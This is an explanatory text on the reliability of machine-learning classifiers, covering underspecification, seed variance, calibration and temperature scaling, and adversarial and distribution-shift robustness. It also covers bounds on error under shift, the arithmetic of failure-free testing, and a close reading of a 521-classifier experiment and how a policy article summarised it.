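D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because which one the procedure returns is arbitrary.

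They distinguish this from structural failure, in which a model must rely on a misleading feature to get the best test score. If the mark predicted the right answer for 97% of the training hospitals' scans, a model would have to use it to get the top score, and models would tend to learn it in every training run. In a real case, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Removing a structural fault lowers test accuracy somewhat, whereas a developer can in principle fix an underspecified model with no loss of test accuracy by adding a requirement, such as "ignore the corner of the image".

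Even a small model can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model, in which early infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. β is the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only β − 1/D, not β and D separately. An illness with β = 0.4 and D = 10 grows at 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 1.3 and D = 1. But the ten-day illness peaks with about 40% of the population infected at once, and the one-day illness with about 3%.

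### Stress tests on near-identical models

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in practice by training the same model many times, changing only small details, usually just the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. The researchers confirmed that the models tied on an ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

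Two of the models sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet. The team trained ResNet-50, a standard model of the time, 50 times. BiT was larger and had already learned from 300 million other images, and the team trained 30 versions of its final stage. The stress tests used artificially degraded photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between versions in brackets.

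| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 versions' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test, while changing the brightness made much less difference. Ordinary test scores were of little use for finding the versions that did best on degraded images, since the correlations between the two sets of scores were statistically indistinguishable from zero. They were somewhat more useful for ObjectNet, with rank correlations of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

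The medical results are similar but come from fewer models. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy within some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation, and the team called the analysis exploratory.

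For language, they produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and tested how well each could judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the main ordinary test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Its rank correlation with accuracy on a stress test of misleadingly similar sentences was only 0.07, though it reached about 0.4 for tests with spelling errors. Scores on most of the stress tests also correlated weakly with one another, so a developer who checks for one weakness cannot assume that the others are absent.

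In a last experiment, the team trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three designs. They then altered the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell by very different amounts from version to version. Some versions had evidently learned more than others about when staff order tests, a pattern that may not hold in another hospital. In a preliminary check, a model without access to the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so a model did not need this pattern to score well.

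### How much of the spread is real

These experiments date from 2020, and later work has both supported and qualified them. In the most careful check, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. To see whether those seeds had produced better models, Jordan split the test images into halves. The best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so the lucky seeds had mostly suited particular test images.

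Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.149 on the actual test. This supports the premise that models trained from different seeds are about equally accurate on familiar data, since their true accuracies vary even less than their test scores.

This noise also makes the low correlations less informative than they look. If only 0.033 of the 0.149 points is real, the correlation between a network's test score and its performance on any fresh set of images cannot exceed about 0.22 (0.033/0.149). Versions that differ only in seed will therefore show weak correlations almost regardless of how accuracy and robustness are related. Among models that truly differ in accuracy, the two can be much more closely related, as in the straight-line plots used for effective robustness. The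 seed experiments show that networks can tie on one test and differ on another, but they do not show that test scores are uninformative.

The spread under distribution shift did remain after Jordan's correction. Across 1,000 ImageNet models, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object, which is over seven times as large but still small in absolute terms. Fifty runs would typically include two models that differ by more than a point on sketches. Jordan could not explain why the variation appears under a shift.

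Some training procedures are unstable. When Jordan adapted the large version of BERT to a sentence-comparison task, true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version. D'Amour and colleagues used the large version, so unstable training may explain part of the variation in their language results. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because their models scored within about a point of one another on the ordinary test.

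In other cases, the differences between seeds are large. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes models that learned to tell whether two shapes are the same. Each set-up had five runs, which differed only in the order of the training examples. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most runs did well on three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two of the five did much worse on all three. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results suggest that some found a general rule and others a shortcut.

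The choice of seed also makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons of medical imaging models whose scores vary by about one point between seeds. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point lead in accuracy left more than a 5% chance that the apparent winner was the worse model. Leads of about one point were unreliable at any test set size. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the one-point estimate comes from test sets of 16 to 188 cases. Jordan's results suggest that much of the variation between seeds on such small sets is sampling noise, which the simulation already counts separately. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate the problem for large test sets.

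### Confidence can change while the answers stay the same

For some pairs of facets, theory alone shows that one does not determine the other. Temperature scaling, the adjustment mentioned earlier, changes a model's calibration without changing any of its answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains why. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores, one for each class, by a positive constant. This has the same effect as raising each probability to a positive power and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so the most probable class stays the same.

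If a model gives a scan probabilities of 90% for "tumour" and 10% for "no tumour", temperature scaling with β = 0.5 takes their square roots, 0.949 and 0.316, and rescales them to 75% and 25%. The model is less confident, but "tumour" still has the higher probability. Multiplying the raw scores by a positive number never changes their order, so the predicted class stays the same for every input. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only adjustment linear in the raw scores that always preserves the predicted class.

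A given accuracy is therefore compatible with good or bad calibration. A two-class model that is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.05 if a very large β pushes every confidence to 100%, and 0.45 if a β near zero pushes every confidence to 50%. Shift robustness and adversarial robustness, as defined earlier, depend only on predicted classes, so the scaling leaves them unchanged too. (An attack that uses the confidences as a guide may find fewer errors after scaling, but the errors are still there.)

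Ordinary training can also improve accuracy at the expense of calibration. Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class. Once a model is right about a training scan, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Going from 90% to 99%, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed the effect of this in a 110-layer network, whose error on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its log loss on them rose. In another experiment, they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large numbers inside the model, and calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

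Developers choose β by minimising log loss on a separate set of labelled examples, which works poorly if the set is too small. If the model happens to make no errors on the set, the loss keeps falling as β grows, so the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. The choice also assumes that later inputs resemble the examples. The mark classifier was already perfectly calibrated at the training hospitals, so choosing β there would not have helped it at other hospitals.

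### Whether accuracy conflicts with adversarial robustness

Calibration and accuracy can vary separately, but a model can have both. Some theorists have argued that accuracy and adversarial robustness, by contrast, conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* for a simple setting where the classifier has one strong clue and many weak ones.

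Suppose the strong clue is +1 or −1 and points to the right answer 95% of the time. Each of the 900 weak clues is a noisy number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.1 for scans with a tumour and −0.1 for scans without. One weak clue is little better than a guess, but the average of all 900 has the right sign on 99.9% of scans. Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.2. That is too little to flip the strong clue, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time. But it is enough to move each weak clue's average from +0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse, and a classifier that averages the weak clues is then right on only 0.1% of scans.

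A cleverer classifier cannot avoid this problem. After the attack, a tumour scan has the weak clues of a healthy scan and, usually, a strong clue that points to a tumour. When it does, it looks exactly like a healthy scan whose strong clue is wrong. Such scans make up 5% of the healthy ones, so a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by calling some of them healthy, and it will then call matching attacked tumour scans healthy at the same rate. To reach 99% accuracy, it can misjudge at most a fifth of the healthy scans with a wrong strong clue, which limits its accuracy under attack to about 19%.

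The result depends on how good the strong clue is. If it were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could use it alone and be 99.9% accurate with or without an attack. The conflict arises only when the clues that an attacker can change add accuracy beyond what the other clues provide. Whether this holds for real images is an empirical question. People recognise most photographs despite tiny changes to the pixels, which suggests that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on many tasks.

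Even when a classifier can be both accurate and robust, developers may fail to find it. The usual defence, adversarial training, adds deliberately altered images to the training data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10 this method raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The paper also constructs a problem in which the best possible classifier is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training still reduces accuracy because it needs more data. On this view, the trade-off comes from learning from limited examples, and additional data can reduce it. A survey, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), mentions a similar suggestion that current training methods cause the trade-off, but reports that researchers had not agreed on the cause.

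For someone reading test scores, a conflict between accuracy and robustness would be worse than underspecification, because very high accuracy would then be evidence of weak robustness. With underspecification, high accuracy is no evidence about robustness either way, and a developer who adds a robustness requirement need not lose any accuracy.

### When accuracy does carry over

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that choosing a model for unfamiliar data by its accuracy on familiar data requires additional assumptions. With suitable assumptions, theorists have derived several limits on a model's error on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on familiar data.

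The simplest one compares how common each kind of case is in the two places. Suppose that no kind of scan, taken together with its correct answer, is more than M times as common at the new hospital as at the old ones. Then the errors can be at most M times as common too:

error at the new hospital ≤ M × error at the old hospitals

For the mark classifier, the share of scans with a misleading mark rises from 5% to 50%, so M is 10 and the limit is 10 × 5% = 50%, which the classifier reaches. If M were 1.2, the limit would be only 6%.

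Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a more general limit. It applies to every classifier in a chosen set, such as all the networks of a certain design:

error at the new hospital ≤ error at the old hospitals + D + λ

Two classifiers in the set may disagree at one rate at the old hospitals and at another rate at the new one. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the set can achieve.

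The proof takes three steps. Let the reference classifier be the one that achieves λ.

1. When a classifier is wrong at the new hospital, either the reference is wrong too or the two disagree. So the classifier's error there is at most the reference's error plus their rate of disagreement.
2. Their rate of disagreement at the new hospital is at most D higher than at the old ones.
3. When they disagree at the old hospitals, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

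Adding these up gives the formula. If the old error is 5%, D is 2% and λ is 6%, the new error is at most 13%.

In the scanner example, suppose the set contains only the tissue classifier and the mark classifier. They disagree on 9.5% of scans at the old hospitals and 50% at the new one, so D is 40.5%. The tissue classifier has the lowest total error, 5% at the old hospitals plus 5% at the new one, so λ is 10%. The limit for both classifiers is therefore 5% + 40.5% + 10% = 55.5%. At the new hospital, the tissue classifier's actual error is 5% and the mark classifier's is 50%. Both are within the limit, but a buyer can't use it to choose between them.

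Each term is hard to check in practice. Developers can estimate D without knowing the correct answers, because measuring disagreement requires only the classifiers' outputs, but they need scans from the new hospital. Saria and Subbaswamy point out that developers generally cannot get data from every place where a model might be used, and some of those places may not exist yet. For a large neural network, D can also be close to 100%, which makes the limit useless. The set of possible networks can be so flexible that some pair agrees on nearly all the old scans and disagrees on nearly all the new ones.

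λ is harder still, because estimating it takes correct answers from the new hospital. A developer who had enough of those could simply measure the model's error there. Otherwise λ has to be assumed small on the basis of medical knowledge, for example that tumours look much the same everywhere. That may be a reasonable assumption, but a test score from the old hospitals does nothing to support it.

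Comparing models can at least show that the data are not enough to choose between them. Teney and colleagues trained several models on the same data while forcing them to rely on different features. Three models that answer questions about images gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, even though they relied on different parts of the images. To choose between such models, developers need outside information, such as expert knowledge of which features matter or test data from the new conditions.

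### How many failure-free tests are enough

Even if use exactly matches the test, a perfect score is limited evidence. Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, independently each time. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough tests that a system with a failure rate of p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

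(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours |

The last row uses the equivalent formula for continuous operation, in which the chance of no failure in t hours at a rate r is e^(−rt). If one failure is allowed, a tester needs 473 tests instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1 in 100. Even a system that fails only once in 1,000 cases, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests.

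A common target for the most dangerous failures in aircraft is one failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that software meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. In 1993, two papers argued that such testing was infeasible. Butler and Finelli based their case partly on this kind of arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is only one half.

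Redundancy can reduce the testing needed if the programs are known to fail independently. If two such programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, both fail together only once in a million, and about 3,000 tests of each would be enough to show this. Butler and Finelli objected that independence is an assumption, and that confirming it at such low rates would take as much testing as it was meant to save. Without it, a tester would need about three million cases to show that joint failures are rarer than one in a million. The same objection applies to two tumour classifiers trained on the same data, since both may have learned to rely on the mark.

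The tests must also be independent. Ten scans from each of 30 patients amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests, because a patient with unusual anatomy may cause errors in all ten scans or in none. Saria and Subbaswamy note that developers commonly assume errors are independent even when outcomes are linked, as in data from neighbouring places or from people who know one another.

The count applies only to cases like those in the test. If the scanner mark were right on 99.99% of the training hospitals' scans, the mark classifier would have a 97% chance of passing 299 tests without an error, yet it would still be wrong half the time elsewhere. More tests at the same hospitals would not help. A tester who knew M could allow for the difference. If M were 10, the tester would have to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at the old hospitals to establish one below 1 in 100 at the new hospital,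 which takes 2,995 tests instead of 299. But finding M requires information about the new hospital's cases, and those can change once the system is in use. Saria and Subbaswamy warn that a decision-support tool can itself change the practice that produces later data. If the classifier's results led radiologists to send different patients for scans, even tests at the new hospital would gradually go out of date.

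## An experiment on more than 500 image classifiers

Theory shows that a model can score well on one reliability measure and badly on another, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, Corso and colleagues scored 521 image classifiers on the same five properties. They took 234 of the models from earlier research and trained the other 287 themselves. They wanted to know which training methods improve which measures, and whether a model that scores well on one measure tends to score well on the others.

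### Tasks, models and tests

The three tasks come from WILDS, a public benchmark whose test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. Corso and colleagues avoided ImageNet because progress on it may not carry over to other tasks.

| Task | Possible answers | Training images | Real shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 182 species | One set of cameras | Two other sets of cameras |
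| Land use in satellite images | 62 uses | Before 2013 | Two later periods |
| Breast cancer in lymph-node slides | Cancer or no cancer | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

Each task also has an artificial shift, made by mildly corrupting the images with software. The team tested out-of-distribution detection by mixing each task's images with images from the other two tasks, microscope images of cells, and random noise. They measured accuracy on 1,024 images but attacked only 128, so the adversarial robustness scores are less precise than the accuracy scores. The calibration score averages over the familiar images and all three shifts, so it depends partly on whether a model becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate.

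The 234 existing models came from the WILDS developers, who were mainly trying to improve robustness to shifts in the data. For each method, they had tried ten random combinations of training settings and kept the best. Tuning the 287 new models would have taken too much computation, so Corso and colleagues chose their settings at random and kept every model. The settings included the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and label smoothing, which trains a model towards, say, 90% confidence instead of 100%. Because some settings were bad, the comparisons between methods focus on each method's best models.

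### What each training method changed

Adversarial training mostly affected adversarial robustness, the property it targets. It greatly increased robustness on the animal and land-use tasks, slightly reduced accuracy on the animal task, and made training about ten times slower. It had little effect on the cancer task, where models were already harder to mislead. Corso and colleagues speculate that tasks with more classes are easier to attack because there are more boundaries to push an image across.

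Data augmentation, which adds edited copies of the training images, had broader effects. On the animal task, the best models trained this way improved on all five measures, most of all on calibration, and their combined score (the average of the five) rose by about 0.08. Augmentation also improved most measures on the cancer task. On the land use task, the gains were smaller and mainly in calibration.

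The team built ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, from up to five models and weighted each model to give the best predictions on familiar validation images. For each result, they generated 50 random ensembles of the same size and kept the one that did best on those images. Ensembles improved all five measures on all three tasks, except for out-of-distribution detection on the animal task. Ensembles of five models did little better than ensembles of four, and did worse on the cancer task.

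Some of this improvement does not come from combining models. Keeping the best of 50 candidates would help even if each candidate were a single model. Calibration also improved when the ensemble contained only one model, because adjusting that model's weight is the same as temperature scaling.

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large general collection of images, a stage called pre-training, and trains it further on the task. Corso and colleagues compared four kinds of pre-training, in which models learned from ImageNet's labels, learned from hashtags on Instagram photographs, matched images with text, or filled in hidden parts of images. On the animal task, all four substantially improved shift robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Filling in hidden parts improved shift robustness most consistently, but even ordinary pre-training on ImageNet helped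 considerably.

On the land-use and cancer tasks, fine-tuning improved every measure except adversarial robustness, which fell well below the baseline on the cancer task. The team suggest that the size of the pre-trained models may be the cause, but they did not test this. Larger versions of one design did slightly better on the animal and land-use tasks and slightly worse on the cancer task, so size had no consistent effect on the scores.

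Other methods helped less. Subgroup-aware training uses information such as which hospital an image came from, either to improve the model's worst results or to make it rely on features that work in every group. It did not improve shift robustness, its main purpose, and its only visible benefit was slightly better calibration on the animal task. Training on additional unlabelled images mainly improved shift robustness on the land-use task, and calibration and out-of-distribution detection on the cancer task. Corso and colleagues caution that a method that showed no benefit in their experiment might work with better settings.

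Temperature scaling usually improved calibration, though less on the cancer task. It had little effect on adversarial robustness or out-of-distribution detection. The experiment did not measure discrimination, which does not always improve with calibration. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent AI agents, while discrimination has worsened in some cases.

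### How large the gains were

Averaged over the three tasks, the best ensemble beat the best baseline by about 0.12 in combined score, and the best fine-tuned model beat it by about 0.08. The poor adversarial robustness of the fine-tuned cancer models lowered the fine-tuning average. On the animal task alone, fine-tuning raised the score by more than 0.1.

Comparing the best model from each group favours methods with more models, because a larger group is more likely to include one that scores high by chance. Suppose a method has no effect and combined scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 5 models will score about 0.05 above the average, and the best of 50 about 0.09 above it. A method with 50 models would then appear to beat a baseline with 5 by about 0.04.

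A rise of 0.40 in calibration alone adds 0.08 to the combined score, so a gain in that score can also come from a single property. The separate scores provide the evidence that augmentation, ensembles and fine-tuning have broad benefits.

The effect of accuracy on the combined score also depends on the task. All the cancer models were more than 70% accurate, so the team rescaled their accuracies from a range of 70% to 100% to a range of 0 to 1. An increase of three percentage points in accuracy therefore adds 0.02 to the combined score on the cancer task but only 0.006 on the others.

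### The correlations

Corso and colleagues then calculated R², the square of the correlation, for each pair of measures. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. It does not show whether the relationship is positive or negative.

| Pair of measures | Animals | Land use | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and shift robustness | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
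| Accuracy and adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and out-of-distribution detection | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Shift robustness and adversarial robustness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shift robustness and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Shift robustness and out-of-distribution detection | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial robustness and calibration | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
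| Adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Calibration and out-of-distribution detection | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Of the 30 R² values, 24 are below 0.2 and half are below 0.05. Squaring makes moderate correlations look small (an R² of 0.2 is a correlation of about 0.45), but most pairs are still close to unrelated, and most of the larger values appear on only one task.

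Shift robustness and calibration are the exception, with an R² of at least 0.2 on every task. Among fine-tuned models alone, R² is higher, at 0.57 for animals, 0.42 for land use and 0.78 for cancer. Corso and colleagues suggest that some measures may become correlated when models start from large pre-trained ones, and call for more research.

Part of this correlation follows from how they defined calibration. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on familiar images and stays just as confident under a shift, while its accuracy drops at every level of confidence. Its ECE under the shift is then equal to the drop in accuracy. Averaging over the four sets of images and dividing by 0.5, as the team did, gives:

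calibration score = 1 − 1.5 × in-distribution accuracy × (1 − shift robustness)

For models with 80% accuracy on familiar images, a shift robustness of 0.80 gives a calibration score of 0.76, and a shift robustness of 0.90 gives 0.88. Among such models, the two scores would be perfectly correlated even though they are meant to measure different properties. Real models are not perfectly calibrated even on familiar images, and their confidence may change under a shift, so the actual correlation is weaker.

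This makes the result less useful for forecasting. Before deployment, a developer may only be able to measure calibration on familiar images, and the table does not show whether that calibration predicts robustness to shifts. In a separate comparison of the WILDS models, calibration on familiar images was related to calibration under shifts on the animal and land-use tasks but not on the cancer task.

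### Correlation within a method

Before calculating the correlations, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its models' scores. They did this to remove correlations that arise only because the collection mixes different methods. But the subtraction also removes any improvement that a method brings to several measures at once.

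Suppose baseline models average 0.75 on shift robustness and 0.60 on calibration, while fine-tuned models average 0.90 and 0.75. Within each group, both scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are uncorrelated. If a researcher pools two groups of equal size, the correlation between the scores is 0.69, and the R² is 0.48. This is because a model with good calibration is probably fine-tuned and therefore probably robust too. If the researcher subtracts each group's averages first, the R² is 0.

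Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A hospital choosing among classifiers from several vendors, who may have used different methods, would want the pooled figure. A developer choosing among 50 versions of a model built with one method would want the figure for that method. The published correlations were calculated within methods, so a good score could still help a buyer compare models built with different methods.

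Pooling would not necessarily produce higher correlations. Adversarial training increases adversarial robustness and can reduce accuracy, so adding adversarially trained models to a collection can make the correlation between those two measures more negative. A pooled correlation also depends on how many models of each kind the collection contains, so it is worth reporting the correlation within each method as well.

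### Other reasons for low correlations

Small test sets weaken correlations by adding noise. If a model's true accuracy under attack is 40%, its measured accuracy on 128 images will typically be off by about four percentage points. If the models in a group also differ in true accuracy by about four points, half the variation in their scores is noise, and a true R² of 0.30 with some other measure would appear as 0.15. If every model were tested on the same images, the noise would affect their scores in similar ways and weaken the correlation less. Noise matters less for accuracy on familiar images, where 1,024 images give a typical error of about one point.

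A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. If two measures have a correlation of 0.8 among all possible models, but researchers test models with only half the usual spread on one of them, the correlation drops to about 0.55 and R² drops from 0.64 to 0.31. The cancer models, for example, all had accuracies above 70%. Only adversarial training consistently produced high scores on adversarial robustness, so the scores of models trained by other methods probably varied less. Subtracting group averages narrowed the ranges further.

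The random settings could raise or lower the correlations. A bad learning rate can damage a model in every respect, so including failed models tends to make measures rise and fall together. Label smoothing changes a model's confidence more directly than its answers, so varying it can change calibration independently of accuracy. Developers who tune their models would remove much of this variation, so the correlations among the models they release could be higher or lower than those in the table.

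Some of the independence may also come from the choice of measures. When Corso and colleagues compared four out-of-distribution detectors on the same models, R² between pairs of detectors ranged from 0.18 to 0.96. Since R² can be as low as 0.18 between two measures of the same property, a low value between measures of different properties is weak evidence that the properties are unrelated. A different detector might have produced a noticeably different table.

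The 521 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests. They are spread over three tasks, and the analysis includes ensembles made from models already in the collection, so they are not independent cases. There are still enough models that a strong relationship within methods is unlikely for most pairs, at least as the team measured them.

### Accuracy and shift robustness

The R² between accuracy and shift robustness is at most 0.07, but this understates how well accuracy on familiar images predicts performance under a shift. Shift robustness is a ratio, and dividing by accuracy on familiar images removes much of the relationship that a forecaster would use.

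Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% on photographs from familiar cameras, and 48%, 60% and 72% on photographs from new ones. Accuracy on the familiar cameras predicts accuracy on the new ones perfectly, but all three have a shift robustness of 0.80. If the ratios varied slightly at random, the correlation between accuracy and shift robustness would be close to zero.

A similar pattern appeared on two of the tasks. When Corso and colleagues plotted the WILDS models' accuracy under each shift against their accuracy on familiar images, the points for animals and land use followed roughly straight lines, while those for cancer were much more scattered. A buyer who needs the most accurate model for a new set of cameras could therefore learn a good deal from ordinary test accuracy, despite the R² of 0.02 in the table.

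A model's accuracy under one shift helped predict its accuracy under another, but less than its accuracy on familiar images did. The same was true of calibration. A model that does well at one unfamiliar hospital may therefore need a separate test at the next one.

### How the policy article described the results

The researchers described these results differently in the CSET article for policymakers, where they wrote that "almost all of these modifications improve only one metric at a time", with pre-training as the most promising exception. But in the paper, ensembles and fine-tuning improved most measures, and the best models with data augmentation improved on all five measures for at least one task. Methods that use unlabelled images also improved more than one measure. Adversarial training and temperature scaling fit the article's description better.

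The CSET article and the paper contradict each other on augmentation. The article uses it as an example of a change with no clear benefit for calibration, but the paper reports that it helped most with calibration. The paper's figures come from the best models, so a summary of all the models might look less favourable, but the article doesn't give that as the reason.

The article also presents the low correlations alongside its claim about training methods, but the correlations cannot support that claim because the team subtracted each method's average effect before calculating them. They show only whether the more robust augmented models are also better calibrated. Finding out whether augmentation improves both robustness and calibration requires comparing augmented models with baselines.

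The CSET article is more positive about pre-training than the paper is. It reports that pre-training improved all the reliability measures but slightly reduced in-distribution accuracy, which is itself one of the five measures. It does not mention the drop in adversarial robustness on the cancer task. A reader who relied on the article could conclude that a pre-trained cancer classifier needs no separate test against attacks, though the article warns elsewhere that a system can adapt well to new environments and still be vulnerable to attacks.

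In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anthony Corso, the paper's first author, writes that the team adjusted the correlations for the effects of training methods. Corso also writes that a model optimised only for accuracy and calibration will generally not perform well on the other measures, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A correlation near zero means that a good score on one measure does not help predict the score on another, which could be good or bad. If the developer optimises accuracy and calibration by building an ensemble or fine-tuning a pre-trained model, the paper's results suggest that some other measures will improve too.

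### The step to real-world performance

Corso and colleagues did not study any of the 521 models in use, so they did not check whether better scores helped ecologists count animals or pathologists find cancers. The CSET article suggests that real-world performance might not improve with the measured scores, but it infers this by analogy, treating real-world performance as one more property that varies independently of the others.

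However, some methods in the same experiment improved several measured properties together, so they might improve unmeasured ones as well. The researchers also consider this possibility, writing that such methods may improve a model "on a more fundamental level".

One way to test the optimistic analogy is to set aside one measured property and try to predict it from the others. On the cancer task, fine-tuning improved accuracy, shift robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection but reduced adversarial robustness. Someone who saw only the four improvements might have expected adversarial robustness to improve too. Someone who saw only the gains in accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection could have correctly predicted the gain in shift robustness. The analogy therefore holds for only some properties, and the experiment can't show whether clinical performance is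 one of them.

The experiment comes closest to measuring real-world performance when it tests models on real images from other cameras, later years and other hospitals. These are still collections of labelled images, and each cancer image is a small patch of a slide, so classifying one is not the same as diagnosing a patient. But the tests do show whether a test score carries over to a new source of data. For animals and land use, models that were more accurate on familiar images were usually more accurate on new ones too. For cancer, accuracy at the training hospitals predicted accuracy at the other two hospitals much less reliably.

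## Wider comparisons of classifiers: which measures correlate

Other researchers have compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data in many more models and datasets than the Stanford experiment. Their results are the strongest evidence that one reliability measure can predict another. The evidence for other pairs of measures is weaker and often depends on which models the researchers compared.

### Accuracy on the line

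In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training image, to the best neural networks of the time. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
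|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to 2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps (pre-trained models) | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
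| Camera traps (models without pre-training) | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models still lost accuracy under these shifts, often a lot, but the loss was predictable. Changing a model's size or settings, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the line.

The lines are straightest after a conversion called the probit, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. In the simplest case, the relationship is:

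probit(accuracy after the shift) = slope × probit(in-distribution accuracy)

With a slope of 0.7, models with in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% would score about 72%, 82% and 95% after the shift.

Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simplified setting where two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. For classifiers that separate the clouds with a flat boundary, the slope is close to α/γ. The random push hardly matters because, in so many dimensions, it almost never lines up with the direction a classifier uses to separate the classes.

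The proof does not apply if someone chooses the push to suit a particular classifier, as an attacker would, which is one reason adversarial robustness need not follow accuracy. Nor does it apply if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. When the team added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images.

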